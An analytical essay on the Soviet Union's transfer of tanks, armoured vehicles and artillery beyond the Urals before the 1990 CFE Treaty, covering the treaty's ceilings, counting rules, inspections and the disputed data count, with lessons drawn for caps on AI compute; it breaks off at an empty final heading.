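# How the Soviet Union moved and reassigned weapons before the 1990 CFE Treaty, and what it implies for caps on AI compute

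## What the CFE Treaty limited and how it counted

The sixteen members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in Paris on 19 November 1990. It capped five kinds of heavy weapon between the Atlantic Ocean and the Ural Mountains: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. A state that held more than its share had to destroy or convert the excess. Before the signing, the Soviet Union moved about 57,300 such weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. It also claimed that several thousand of those still in Europe did not count because naval, coastal or rocket forces held them. Anyone drafting a compute cap (a limit on the AI chips a state or company may hold, or on the computation it may use to train a model) has to plan for similar behaviour,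 because those who expect a cap can act before it takes effect.

The two alliances negotiated in Vienna from 1973 to February 1989 over cutting troop numbers in Central Europe, but reached no agreement. According to the US Senate report on the CFE Treaty (in the part online as the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*), the main obstacle was that they could not agree on how many forces the Pact had there. The CFE talks, which opened in Vienna on 9 March 1989, mainly covered equipment instead of soldiers and included the whole European part of the Soviet Union.

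NATO wanted equal ceilings because the Warsaw Pact would have to make most of the cuts to reach them. Western planners had a ratio of roughly five to one in mind for tanks. Before the talks began, the Pact had about 2.7 times as much equipment of the relevant kinds in Europe as NATO, and the Soviet Union alone had about twice as much as NATO. NATO governments feared an attack at short notice, followed by a larger one fed by reserves from inside the Soviet Union, and for forty years they had relied on nuclear weapons to make up the difference. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years* records that even on the reduced figures the states declared at signature, the eastern group had to give up 34,665 items and NATO 12,914, and that most of NATO's share was East German equipment that came with German unification.

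Signing the treaty triggered an exchange of data on holdings and created a body to handle disputes, but inspections and destruction had to wait until the states began applying the whole treaty provisionally in July 1992. The treaty formally entered into force on 9 November 1992, the date on the cover of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), the British government's printed text. The states had 40 months to finish their reductions, which they counted from July 1992, so the ceilings became binding only in November 1995.

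### The ceilings

The treaty gave each alliance the same ceiling in each category. The drafters called the alliances "groups of States Parties", partly because France disliked a deal between blocs. A second limit, which negotiators called the sufficiency rule, was meant to keep any one country from holding more than about a third of everything the treaty allowed in Europe. Only the Soviet Union was large enough for this limit to matter.

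The Soviet Union's own maximum was slightly below the single-state limit for tanks and artillery, and equal to it in the other three categories. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) explains that the Pact members divided up their group's allowance in a treaty they signed in Budapest on 3 November 1990, which gave the Soviet Union 13,150 tanks and 13,175 artillery pieces.

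| Category | Ceiling for each group | Limit for any one state | Soviet maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 13,150 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 13,175 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| All five | 78,800 | 53,650 | 52,975 |

(A later page of the Senate report gives 5,500 as the single-state limit for aircraft. This looks like a misprint: the percentage beside it fits 5,150, which is the number in the treaty.)

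Much of the bargaining was over definitions, because they determined how many weapons fell into each category. NATO first wanted to define a tank as a vehicle of at least 26 tonnes, then 20, while the Warsaw Pact wanted to include anything over 16. In June 1990 they agreed on a minimum of 16.5 tonnes unladen and a gun of at least 75 millimetres, which closed a gap that could have let light tanks escape the limits.

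A state could not get under a ceiling by putting weapons into storage. Each group could keep at most 16,500 of its 20,000 tanks in active units and had to place the rest in fenced storage sites that it declared to the other parties. The stored tanks still counted towards the 20,000. The treaty also set lower limits for ground equipment in particular zones, to prevent either side from massing its permitted weapons in Central Europe or on the northern and southern flanks.

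### Where the limits applied

The treaty's area of application was its members' land territory from the Atlantic to the Urals, including their European islands. For the Soviet Union, this meant everything west of the Ural River and the Caspian Sea. Part of Turkey and all of the United States and Canada lay outside the area.

A 1986 agreement in Stockholm on advance notice of military exercises had already used the eastern boundary, and later that year both alliances accepted it for talks on cuts. NATO gained from this, because the failed Vienna talks had covered only Central Europe and left out the western Soviet Union. The boundary also suited the treaty's purpose of preventing a sudden offensive in Europe, since a tank in Siberia was weeks or months away from joining one. Finally, it spared North America from inspection, because a demand to inspect Siberia would presumably have brought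 a Soviet demand to inspect the United States. Some European allies were already unhappy with American proposals for inspections at factories and transit points that would burden them but not the United States or Canada.

A tank east of the line did not count against any ceiling, and no inspector had the right to visit it. Other states could monitor it only by national technical means, their own monitoring tools, chiefly satellites. Article XV of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, in the copy from the US Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, forbade states to interfere with one another's satellites or to hide equipment from them in ways that impeded verification. Article XIX let a state leave the treaty, on 150 days' notice, if another state built up weapons outside the limits on a scale that plainly threatened the balance in Europe, but it did not let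 any state force another to destroy tanks in Kazakhstan.

### The counting rule

Inside the area, Article III settled what counted. All weapons in the five categories "within the area of application shall be subject to the numerical limitations", except for those that fell under one of seven exemptions. A state could use an exemption only "in a manner consistent with [its] normal practices". The Foreign and Commonwealth Office text lists the seven as follows:

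- weapons still in manufacture, including testing that belongs to manufacture;
- weapons that a state uses only for research and development;
- weapons in historical collections;
- decommissioned weapons awaiting disposal, at no more than eight declared sites and up to one per cent of a state's holdings or 250 items, whichever is greater;
- weapons awaiting export, or refurbishment for export, that are in the area only temporarily;
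- armoured combat vehicles and multi-purpose attack helicopters in the hands of internal security organisations;
- weapons crossing the area on the way from one place outside it to another, for at most seven days.

Weapons counted by default, and a state could leave one out only if it fell under a listed exemption. Whether a weapon counted depended on what it was and where it was. Only the exemption for internal security forces depended on which organisation held the equipment, and it did not cover tanks or artillery. A separate article also limited its use. If a state gave such forces more than 1,000 armoured infantry fighting vehicles, the surplus counted. There was no exemption for navies, coastal troops or missile forces, which is why the other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet claim that the ground weapons of those forces were exempt.

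The drafters foresaw that states might shift weapons between services. Under Article XII, a state that reassigned equipment from its conventional armed forces to another organisation had to notify all the other parties of the numbers and types by the day the change took effect. If a state reported unusually many exempt weapons in more than two consecutive annual exchanges, the others could demand an explanation.

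Aircraft were a partial exception. The two sides could not agree on land-based naval aircraft, so they covered them in a separate declaration that was politically binding but not an obligation under international law. It allowed each group 430 of these aircraft outside the treaty's limits, with no more than 400 for any one country. The cap was meant to stop the Soviet Union from avoiding the treaty's limits by moving aircraft from its air force to its navy.

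### What a state had to destroy

The number of weapons a state had to get rid of was its reduction liability. Article VIII fixed this separately for each category, as a minimum:

reduction liability = (holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever is higher) − permitted maximum

A state met its liability by destroying weapons or, within limits, by converting them or putting them to harmless use. It could destroy a tank by cutting it up, blowing it up or smashing it with a wrecking ball. A quarter of the reductions were due after 16 months, 60 per cent after 28 and all of them after 40. States had to carry them out inside the area, at sites open to inspectors, and with equipment they had declared present in the area at signature. Moving a surplus weapon east of the Urals after signature did not reduce the liability. A state could transfer equipment and part of its liability to its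 allies, but only if another member of the group took on the liability it gave up.

The words "whichever is higher" did most to discourage late removals. Suppose a country has 1,000 tanks in the area, a permitted maximum of 600, and the chance to move 300 tanks out of the area.

| When the 300 tanks leave | Count at signature | Count at entry into force | Tanks to destroy | Tanks the country still owns |
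|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| After signature | 1,000 | 700 | 400 | 600 |
| Before signature | 700 | 700 | 100 | 900 |

If the 300 tanks leave after signature, the higher count is still 1,000 and the country must still destroy 400. It destroys them out of the 700 left in the area and ends up with 300 tanks there and 300 outside, so it has paid to move tanks and gained nothing. If the same tanks leave before signature, neither count includes them, and the country destroys only 100. Each tank it moves before signature is one fewer to destroy, until the surplus is gone. If it had moved 400 early, it would have destroyed none and kept all 1,000. The formula also works against a state that brings weapons in, since a country that added 200 tanks between the two dates would have to destroy 600.

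The earliest reference date, when holdings are counted to set how much a state must give up, was therefore the day of signature. All the negotiating states knew that date was coming, and the formula took no account of what they had held before it. Based on the holdings it declared at signature, the Soviet Union had to give up 7,575 tanks, 9,890 armoured combat vehicles, 763 artillery pieces and 1,461 aircraft. The total of 19,689 items was about a third of the number it had already moved beyond the Urals. In answers to senators that appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Additional Questions Asked by Senator Biden on the March Hearing*, the US administration conceded that the early removals were not illegal, though they "diminished markedly" what the Soviet Union had to reduce.

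### Inspections and disputes

States checked one another's figures through on-site inspections. Each state had to accept a quota of inspections based on its number of objects of verification. An object of verification was, roughly, a regiment, air wing or separate battalion that held limited equipment, or a storage site, repair unit, training establishment or airfield where such equipment was regularly present. Under the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection*, the quota was 20 per cent of a state's objects in the first 120 days, 10 per cent in each of the next three years, 20 per cent in the following 120 days, and 15 per cent a year after that. Inspections to watch equipment being destroyed were additional to this quota, and the inspected state could not refuse them. Inspectors could record serial numbers before the destruction and compare them afterwards.

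The Soviet Union came up with this way of setting quotas. NATO had proposed basing them on land area and quantity of equipment, which would have meant especially many visits to the Soviet Union, but it gave way. The American administration still expected some 180 inspections on Soviet soil in the first 120 days, which implies about 900 objects. But the quota fell with the number of units, regardless of how much equipment each unit held. A state with 900 objects that merged or dissolved 300 of them would face 120 opening inspections instead of 180, even if it kept every tank. When the Soviet Union declared fewer objects than American officials had expected, they attributed much of the gap to withdrawals and restructuring that the treaty allowed. They also pointed out that inspectors would see more equipment on each visit.

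Ordinary inspections went to declared sites, the places where a state had reported one or more objects of verification, and the host could not refuse them. A team named its first site between one and sixteen hours after landing, and the host normally had nine hours to get the team there. The inspectors could inspect the whole site, except areas that belonged solely to an object of verification they had not chosen, and compare their count with the latest declaration. If the numbers differed, the host had to explain where the missing equipment was or where the extra equipment had come from.

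Outside the declared sites, inspectors could request a challenge inspection of any area of up to 65 square kilometres within the treaty's territory. The host had two hours to accept or refuse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Section VIII. Challenge Inspection Within Specified Areas*. If it refused, it had to give the inspectors "all reasonable assurance" that the area held no equipment limited by the treaty, and the attempt did not count towards the quota. Challenge inspections were capped at 15 per cent of the number of declared-site inspections until the reductions were complete and checked, and at 23 per cent a year afterwards. For the Soviet Union, the cap was about 27 in the opening period.

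How easily inspectors could reach a weapon depended on who held it. The protocol did not treat a unit as an object of verification if its equipment was not in service with the state's conventional armed forces. Such a unit did not add to the inspection quota, and foreign inspectors could visit it only through a challenge inspection, which the host could refuse. A tank in a naval infantry regiment counted under Article III like any other tank, but it was much harder to inspect.

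States took disagreements about any of this to the Joint Consultative Group, on which every signatory sat. Its remit under Article XVI of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* included compliance, possible circumvention and differences of interpretation. It began work when the treaty was signed, some twenty months before the first inspection. The Group could decide only if no state objected, so a state whose figures were in dispute could block a ruling against it. The other states could still withhold ratification, and the treaty could not formally enter into force until every signatory had ratified it.

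## Moving 57,300 weapons beyond the Urals

On 7 December 1988, three months before the CFE talks opened in Vienna, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that his country would cut its armed forces by half a million troops without waiting for a treaty. The cut included withdrawing 10,000 tanks from Europe, about half of them from Eastern Europe. On 18 January 1989 he promised to destroy the tanks withdrawn from Eastern Europe or convert them to civilian use. The American government welcomed the plan because it saw no prospect of an early agreement in Vienna.

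Withdrawals began that January. Roughly halfway through the programme, American intelligence officers judged that the Soviet army had made about half of the cuts Gorbachev had promised in Eastern Europe, but a much smaller share of those he had promised for the whole area up to the Urals. By October 1989 there were claims that the withdrawn tanks were not being scrapped. *Moscow Arms for Arms Control* (Kosminsky, 1989), a short paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, reported that many of them had gone to bases and depots beyond the Urals. Its only evidence was unnamed "private industry sources", but the Soviet government later said the transfers had begun in January 1989.

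Then the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, and the limited cut became a general withdrawal. Moscow agreed with Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Germany to bring its forces home. In the summer of 1990, the United States began pressing for assurances about the weapons that had gone east. General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, described many of the movements at a Pentagon press conference in early October. On 13 October, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, sent the US secretary of state, James Baker, a letter listing the types and amounts of equipment that had left. So the American government knew about the transfers and their rough size five weeks before it signed the treaty.

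### Where the weapons went

The Soviet government published a breakdown seven months after the signing, in its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), which its delegate gave to the Joint Consultative Group in Vienna on 14 June. The breakdown covers tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery, but not aircraft or helicopters.

| Category | To units in the east | Into storage | For replacement and repair | Total moved |
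|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 8,000 | 8,400 | 0 | 16,400 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 11,200 | 4,700 | 0 | 15,900 |
| Artillery | 1,600 | 16,400 | 7,000 | 25,000 |
| All three | 20,800 | 29,500 | 7,000 | 57,300 |

A little over a third of the weapons went to military units in the eastern Soviet Union, which used them to replace or add to what they had. These units took 70 per cent of the armoured vehicles and about half of the tanks, but only 6 per cent of the artillery. The Soviet government said it would gradually use up the stored weapons as older ones wore out.

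Many of the stored tanks were in poor condition. The week before the signing, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Fewer Warsaw Pact Weapons to Be Destroyed* that satellite pictures showed them standing in the open in Siberia instead of inside buildings, where crews could have kept them ready for use. American officials thought restoring them to peak condition would take two years or more.

### Whether the totals add up

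The Soviet Union gave the other states figures for its ground weapons in the area of application on three dates between 1988 and the signing.

| Category | 1 July 1988 | 1 August 1990 | 18 November 1990 | Total fall | Share of the fall before August 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 41,580 | 24,898 | 20,694 | 20,886 | 80% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 32,320 | 29,348 | 28,452 | 90% |
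| Artillery | 42,400 | 18,300 | 13,828 | 28,572 | 84% |
| All three | 141,780 | 75,518 | 63,870 | 77,910 | 85% |

(One published American table of these figures contains two slips. It gives the August total as 78,518, although the entries add up to 75,518. It also gives the fall in armoured vehicles as 27,452, which makes the overall fall 1,000 too small.)

The Soviet account explains nearly all of the fall of 77,910. Besides the 57,300 weapons it had moved, the Soviet Union said it had destroyed or exported 10,900 and altered 8,900 armoured carriers so that they no longer met the treaty's definition. These add up to 77,100, which is 810 short of the total. The tank figures fit as well. The number of tanks fell by 20,886, of which 16,400 went east. That leaves 4,486, and Soviet diplomats said their country had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000.

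The figures match less closely than they appear to, because the signature figure omits several thousand ground weapons still in Europe that the Soviet Union had assigned to naval and coastal forces. If we include those weapons and the corrections that Soviet officials made in February 1991, the fall is 73,489, about 3,600 less than the Soviet account explains.

New production could explain a difference in that direction. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control* (1990) puts average Soviet output at 3,400 tanks a year under Gorbachev. For every new tank that joined a unit in Europe, one more old tank had to leave to produce the same net fall. The figures therefore show no large unexplained loss, but they are too rough to confirm any single entry.

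### How quickly they left

A withdrawal spread over two years looks like a military reorganisation, but if most of the equipment left in the last few weeks, it looks much more like an attempt to beat the treaty. Kosminsky, who also wrote the Heritage Foundation's paper of 14 November 1990, took the second view, writing that most of the equipment had moved "in a matter of weeks" and that Western governments were reportedly astonished at the speed.

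The Soviet figures do not support this. They show that 85 per cent of the fall in holdings came before August 1990. If the removals began in January 1989, holdings fell by about 3,500 weapons a month until August 1990 and about 3,250 a month from then until the signing, so the pace hardly changed. These rates cover every kind of removal, including destruction and conversion. The Soviet government did not publish separate dates for the transfers.

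The August figure came from the Soviet government, which had an interest in making the withdrawals look gradual, but there are other reasons to doubt that most of the weapons left in the last few weeks. Kosminsky had reported tanks going beyond the Urals a year earlier. American officials also seem to have believed that most of the equipment had left before the autumn. The Los Angeles Times reported that, shortly before the signing, the United States proposed calculating the reductions from September holdings instead of current ones, hoping to make "several thousand" more Soviet weapons eligible for destruction. If most of the 57,300 had left in the preceding weeks, using September holdings would have added tens of thousands.

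Still, the evidence as a whole fits a long withdrawal that probably ended in some hurry. In the autumn of 1990 American intelligence had trouble following equipment out of the area, especially when it came from disbanded units or covered storage. About 3,000 items reached the east so late that they may still have been in Europe on the day of signature. Shevardnadze had told reporters in New York on 3 October that he expected the Soviet Union to have some 76,000 ground weapons in the area at the end of the year. Its declaration at signature came to about 68,000, even with the February corrections and the naval and coastal weapons added. Either more equipment left in the last weeks than he had expected, or his figure, which is close to the August total, was already out of date.

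The speed of the transfers also affects how dangerous they were. The Heritage Foundation's paper argued that weapons that had left in weeks could return in weeks. If the move took nearly two years, a return on that scale would probably also take many months. First, the Soviet army would have had to repair much of the equipment and find crews for it. General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, thought the Soviet Union would need months to mobilise and train forces with the stored equipment.

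### The effect on what the Soviet Union had to destroy

With a maximum of 13,150 tanks, the Soviet Union would have had a reduction liability on its July 1988 holdings of

41,580 − 13,150 = 28,430 tanks.

Koulik and Kokoski (1991), in *Verification of the CFE Treaty*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, give the corrected figure for holdings at signature as 20,725, which leads to

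20,725 − 13,150 = 7,575 tanks.

The number of tanks the Soviet Union would have to eliminate under the treaty fell by 20,855. It had moved 16,400 of these beyond the Urals. It had destroyed, converted or exported most of the others, which also lowered the number but did not add to its reserve in Asia.

The same calculation works for the other two ground categories. The middle column of the table below adds the transferred weapons back to the corrected signature holdings to isolate the effect of moving them.

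| Category | Liability on July 1988 holdings | Liability at signature if the moved weapons had stayed | Actual liability at signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 28,430 | 23,975 | 7,575 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 37,800 | 25,790 | 9,890 |
| Artillery | 29,225 | 25,763 | 763 |
| All three | 95,455 | 75,528 | 18,228 |

On the day of signature, the Soviet Union was still above its maximum in all three categories of ground weapons, so every weapon it had transferred was one fewer it had to give up. The transfers reduced the total it had to give up by about three quarters. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* makes a slightly weaker claim, that Moscow would have had to destroy "most" of the weapons if it had left them in place. The effect was largest for artillery. Without the transfers, the Soviet Union would have had to give up more than 25,000 pieces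 instead of 763.

The total of 95,455 is close to the American government's estimate. The government told senators that at 1988 levels the Soviet Union would have had to destroy "on the order of 100,000" items. The Los Angeles Times, however, gave 100,000 as the figure for the whole Warsaw Pact, and the Heritage Foundation had expected about 80,000 from the Soviet Union alone. The newspaper also published calculations by the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, of the cuts that the proposed ceilings would require. When the talks began, the Pact would have had to cut its weapons by about 60 per cent and NATO by about 10 per cent. By November 1990, withdrawals on both sides had reduced these figures to about 40 per cent and 3 per cent.

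All of these comparisons assume that the Soviet government would have signed the same treaty however many weapons it had to destroy. Perhaps it would have, since it accepted the outline of NATO's proposal in March 1989, when its holdings were still very high. But it settled its own maximum for tanks and artillery only in November 1990, after it had moved most of the weapons. Faced with destroying more than 95,000 ground weapons, it might have demanded higher ceilings or more time, or refused to sign. The figure of 57,300 is a sound measure of how much the transfers reduced the Soviet obligation to destroy weapons under the treaty as written, but it is less certain that NATO could have obtained a treaty requiring the destruction of those weapons.

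Only 15 per cent of the fall in Soviet ground holdings came after August 1990, but it cut the number of ground weapons the Soviet Union would have to give up by more than a third. Between August and the signing, this number fell from 11,748 to 7,575 for tanks and from 5,125 to 763 for artillery pieces. The effect was large because holdings were already much closer to the ceilings, so each thousand weapons removed was a larger share of the remaining surplus. Some of this late fall may reflect weapons that the Soviet Union reassigned to its navy instead of moving.

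Moving equipment also reduced the number of inspections. NATO had expected the Soviet Union to declare about 1,600 objects of verification, which would have meant 320 opening inspections. It declared 895, which meant about 180. Koulik and Kokoski list several causes. The two sides had agreed not to count 120 regiments and battalions in Eastern Europe that had already lost all their equipment limited by the treaty, and the Soviet Union removed another 80 sites from its list because of the withdrawals there. It also seems to have taken all such equipment out of its chemical and communications units, which eliminated a further 360 objects.

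### Evasion or by-product

Soviet officials never said that they had moved the weapons to escape the treaty. In its June 1991 statement, the Soviet Union attributed the transfers to its unilateral cuts, its withdrawal from Eastern Europe and a new defensive military doctrine. In talks with Western governments, Soviet representatives also said that they had too little storage space west of the Urals for the returning weapons, too little new production, and too few destruction facilities inside the treaty's area to meet its deadlines.

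The cuts and the withdrawal began before the CFE talks did, and they explain why a great deal of equipment left its units. The American government accepted that some of the early removals would have happened even if the negotiators had finished sooner. But the number of Soviet tanks in Europe fell by more than 20,000, and Gorbachev had announced a withdrawal of only 10,000. Much of the retreat from Eastern Europe was also still to come when the treaty was signed. The Soviet Union had more than 18,000 ground weapons there, in addition to the 57,300 it had already moved beyond the Urals.

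Gorbachev's promise about the 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe is harder to judge. Kosminsky accused him of breaking it in October 1989. By November 1990, the Los Angeles Times reported, Soviet officials were saying they had destroyed or converted as many as half of the 10,000 withdrawn tanks, which would match the promise almost exactly. But the fall in Soviet holdings leaves only about 4,500 tanks that could have been destroyed, converted or exported. Unless new tanks had joined the European forces, the Soviet Union was still somewhat short of its promise when it signed the treaty.

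The advantage of moving the weapons to Siberia was that the treaty did not apply there. A lack of storage space does not explain much of the move. The Soviet army's western depots may well have been full as it brought weapons home, but it left many of the tanks outside in Siberia, and leaving them outside in European Russia would have taken far less effort.

Re-equipping the eastern forces is a better explanation, at least for the tanks and armoured vehicles that went to units, which could use modern equipment from European divisions to replace older models. The Heritage Foundation objected that the Soviet Union already had 11,500 tanks facing China's 7,500, none of which were modern. This shows that the eastern forces did not need to grow, but an army with enough tanks may still want to replace its old ones. The explanation fails for artillery, because units took only 1,600 of the 25,000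 pieces that went east.

The shortage of destruction facilities was a real problem. To dispose of 95,455 ground weapons in 40 months, the Soviet Union would have had to process almost 2,400 a month. To dispose of 18,228, it had to process about 460. But a state that moves weapons because it could not destroy them in time is moving them to avoid the treaty's destruction requirement, which is the critics' main point.

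Some Soviet diplomats also mentioned the cost of destruction. No one could reliably estimate this in roubles, but the US Army budgeted about $10,000 to cut up one tank. At that price, destroying 16,400 tanks would have cost $164 million. The Heritage Foundation pointed out that a country building 3,400 tanks a year could pay for destruction by building fewer, and that moving heavy equipment 1,000 miles was also very expensive. The cost argument therefore looks weak, although local commanders may have found trains easier to obtain than cutting equipment.

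Richard Kerr, the acting director of the CIA, compared the transfers to the "Oklahoma land rush", in which settlers raced to claim land as soon as the government opened it. The comparison fits the scale of the movement and its last weeks better than it fits the steady removals of the previous year and a half. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee attributed the transfers partly to the unilateral cuts and the agreements with Eastern European governments, but also said that the Soviet defence establishment had "sought to avoid the destruction requirements" of the treaty. The committee did not say how much of the equipment had moved for each reason, and the available figures are not enough to determine this.

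The committee's view fits the evidence best. The cuts and the retreat explain why so many weapons left their units, but not why the Soviet Union sent five times as many across the Urals as it destroyed or exported. A desire to avoid destroying weapons explains this choice much better, especially for the artillery.

The Soviet Union could have moved the weapons to avoid destroying them without planning to bring them back. The Heritage Foundation argued that Gorbachev would not have paid for such a large move unless his generals meant to keep the equipment in working order. But a government preparing a reserve for a war in Europe would hardly have left its tanks in the snow. An army can also keep old weapons for spare parts or possible export, or because its officers dislike scrapping what they spent decades acquiring. American defence officials decided that they did not need on-site inspections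 of the Siberian depots, because satellites would show any attempt to reactivate the tanks.

### Why the transfers were lawful

The treaty did not forbid removals before signature, and no other agreement froze forces during the talks. Gorbachev's promise to destroy the tanks from Eastern Europe was political, so breaking it would have damaged his credibility without violating international law.

General treaty law did not prohibit the transfers either. Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules for treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty lasts from signature until the treaty enters into force or the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the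 convention, had proposed a similar duty for states that were still negotiating, but governments removed it before adopting the final text. The Soviet Union signed the CFE Treaty on 19 November 1990, so its duty began after nearly all the weapons had left.

Even an earlier duty might not have covered the transfers. Moving tanks to Siberia served the treaty's aims, since it made a surprise attack in Europe less likely. American officials quoted by Koulik and Kokoski called it "an important step for stability", even if the Soviet Union kept the equipment in use. A state trying to prove a breach would have had to show that taking weapons out of Europe defeated a treaty meant to reduce them there. It could have argued that destroying the surplus was itself one of the treaty's purposes.

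Critics such as Kosminsky therefore appealed to the spirit of the negotiations, while governments objected to the results. In a written answer recorded in Hansard (1991), the British foreign office minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament in March 1991 that the stockpiling was "not illegal under the treaty", but that it was a concern because the weapons were potentially threatening and just outside the treaty's area. The American government shared that concern and also feared that the Soviet Union would use the equipment to build up its forces in Asia. Western governments spent the following months seeking a promise about what would happen to the equipment.

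When the talks began, NATO considered proposing a freeze on weapon levels to stop either side from moving equipment out of Europe. The Los Angeles Times reported that it dropped the idea for two reasons. A freeze would have kept Soviet forces in Eastern Europe just as pressure was building to remove them, and some NATO members wanted to sell or give their older weapons to allies outside Europe. The United States itself transferred hundreds of tanks out of Europe during the negotiations.

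Opinions later differed on what else the negotiators could have done. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee thought the only practical alternative was to finish the treaty sooner. Koulik and Kokoski, one of whom was a Soviet researcher, considered the freedom to move weapons before signature a loophole that both superpowers had used. They suggested that the states could have negotiated a ban on such moves outside the treaty.

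NATO's first objection applied to a freeze, which would have fixed weapons in place, but not to an earlier reference date. If the treaty had used each state's holdings in March 1989 to calculate how many weapons it had to destroy, the Soviet Union could still have brought its tanks home from Hungary or sent them to Siberia, but it would have had to destroy the same number. The American proposal to use September 1990 holdings worked the same way. By then, however, the Soviet Union had already moved most of the weapons and had little reason to agree. The negotiators kept the date of signature as the reference date.

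## The disputed count on the day of signature

The treaty based each state's reductions on what it held at signature, but each state counted its own weapons. On 18 November 1990, the day before the leaders signed the treaty in Paris, delegates from the 22 states laid out books of data on tables in Vienna's Hofburg Palace. The books listed each country's military units, their locations and how many weapons they held in the treaty's five categories. The delegates walked from table to table collecting copies, and Lynn Hansen, an American negotiator, remembered the room as having the "aura of a bazaar".

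Within days the Western delegations were alarmed. The Soviet Union had declared 71,645 weapons, and American officials told President George H. W. Bush that it had left out another 20,000 to 40,000. It had also declared only 895 objects of verification, the units and sites that determined how many inspections it had to accept. In early October the chief Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, had told other diplomats informally that his country would have 1,600 of these at signature and about 1,500 after completing its reductions.

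The other states could not quickly check these figures, because inspections would not start for another twenty months. They could only compare the figures with their own intelligence and with what Soviet officials had told them earlier. The United States, Britain, Germany and Canada questioned the data in the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's body for disputes, which met almost continuously from late November.

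### How the estimate fell

The treaty gave states 90 days after signature to correct their data. The Soviet Union used this period to add exactly 1,000 weapons.

| Category | Soviet declaration, November 1990 | First American estimate of what was missing | Soviet additions, February 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,694 | 6,000–11,000 | 31 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 29,348 | 12,000 | 542 |
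| Artillery | 13,828 | 12,000 | 110 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,445 | 3,000 | 166 |
| Attack helicopters | 1,330 | not listed | 151 |
| All five | 71,645 | 33,000–38,000 | 1,000 |

By January 1991, US intelligence had also sharply lowered its estimate of the gap, to between 2,000 and 3,000 weapons. The transfers beyond the Urals, which Shevardnadze had described in his October letter, explained most of the original difference. After this revision, the count was no longer a serious obstacle to ratification, but the dispute over weapons reassigned to other services was.

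American officials still believed that the Soviet declaration was wrong. Their best evidence concerned weapons destroyed after the signing. Douglas MacEachin, who led the CIA's arms control staff, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in July 1991 that analysts had watched the Soviet army destroy undeclared ground weapons in the treaty's area. They were certain of about 800 and suspected that there were more. He thought these weapons were among the 10,900 that the Soviet Union claimed to have eliminated before signature. Soviet officials had used the term "written off" with the Americans, which suggests that the army had removed the weapons from its books before it had finished cutting them up.

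The Soviet Union also left about 1,000 aircraft, most of them apparently old, out of its declaration, but made no attempt to hide them. Many were in storage at airfields. After other states raised the matter, it added 166 aircraft but still left out about 800. Soviet officials admitted that these were in the area but argued that they were too old to meet the treaty's definition of a combat aircraft. The treaty exempted retired weapons awaiting disposal, but the Soviet Union had not claimed this exemption, which was limited to one per cent of holdings and would have covered only about 700 weapons of all kinds. The dispute mattered because the Soviet Union had to give up only 1,461 aircraft, and counting another 800 would have increased that number by more than half.

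It was harder to decide whether weapons that reached the east after the signing should have counted. MacEachin said between 800 and 1,000 had arrived at depots there about a month after the signing. The committee's later report put the possible total at about 3,000. Richard Kerr, the acting director of the CIA, told the senators, "We only know, sir, where it ended up." Analysts knew when the weapons had arrived but not when they had crossed the Urals.

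The crossing date mattered because each undeclared weapon still in the area at signature reduced the number the Soviet Union had to destroy. Counting the 3,000 weapons that crossed late and the 800 that analysts saw being destroyed would have raised the number of ground weapons it had to give up from 18,228 to about 22,000, or by roughly a fifth.

### The claim of 18,000

Republican senator Jesse Helms made a much larger claim at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's meeting on 25 July 1991. He said that American intelligence had found about 18,000 undeclared Soviet weapons inside the treaty's area. By his calculation, the Soviet Union should have had to give up 37,670 weapons instead of 19,670. He called the declaration a fraud that could justify refusing to ratify the treaty.

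General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, gave Helms a different explanation of the figure at the same hearing. The Soviet Union said it had moved, destroyed or converted about 74,000 weapons, and the United States could not individually trace about 18,000 of them. Some were in covered storage, and others were scattered across a very large country. An untraced tank might have remained west of the Urals, been moved to a Siberian warehouse, or been scrapped.

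Galvin's explanation also helps explain why the published estimates conflict. A week earlier, Gertz (1991), in *Moscow's CFE data proves to be false*, had reported in the Washington Times that the difference between the American and Soviet figures had fallen from 40,000 to 17,000, still far above the January estimate of 2,000 to 3,000. Most likely, the 17,000 figure covered every removal that analysts had not confirmed, while the January estimate covered only weapons they thought the Soviet Union might have failed to declare.

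Galvin did not show that all 18,000 had left the area in time. After hearing secret and public testimony, the committee concluded that the United States would never be able to confirm whether they were there on the day of signature. Helms's figure is therefore an upper limit on what the Soviet Union might have concealed, and there is no direct evidence for most of it.

### Why American intelligence lost count

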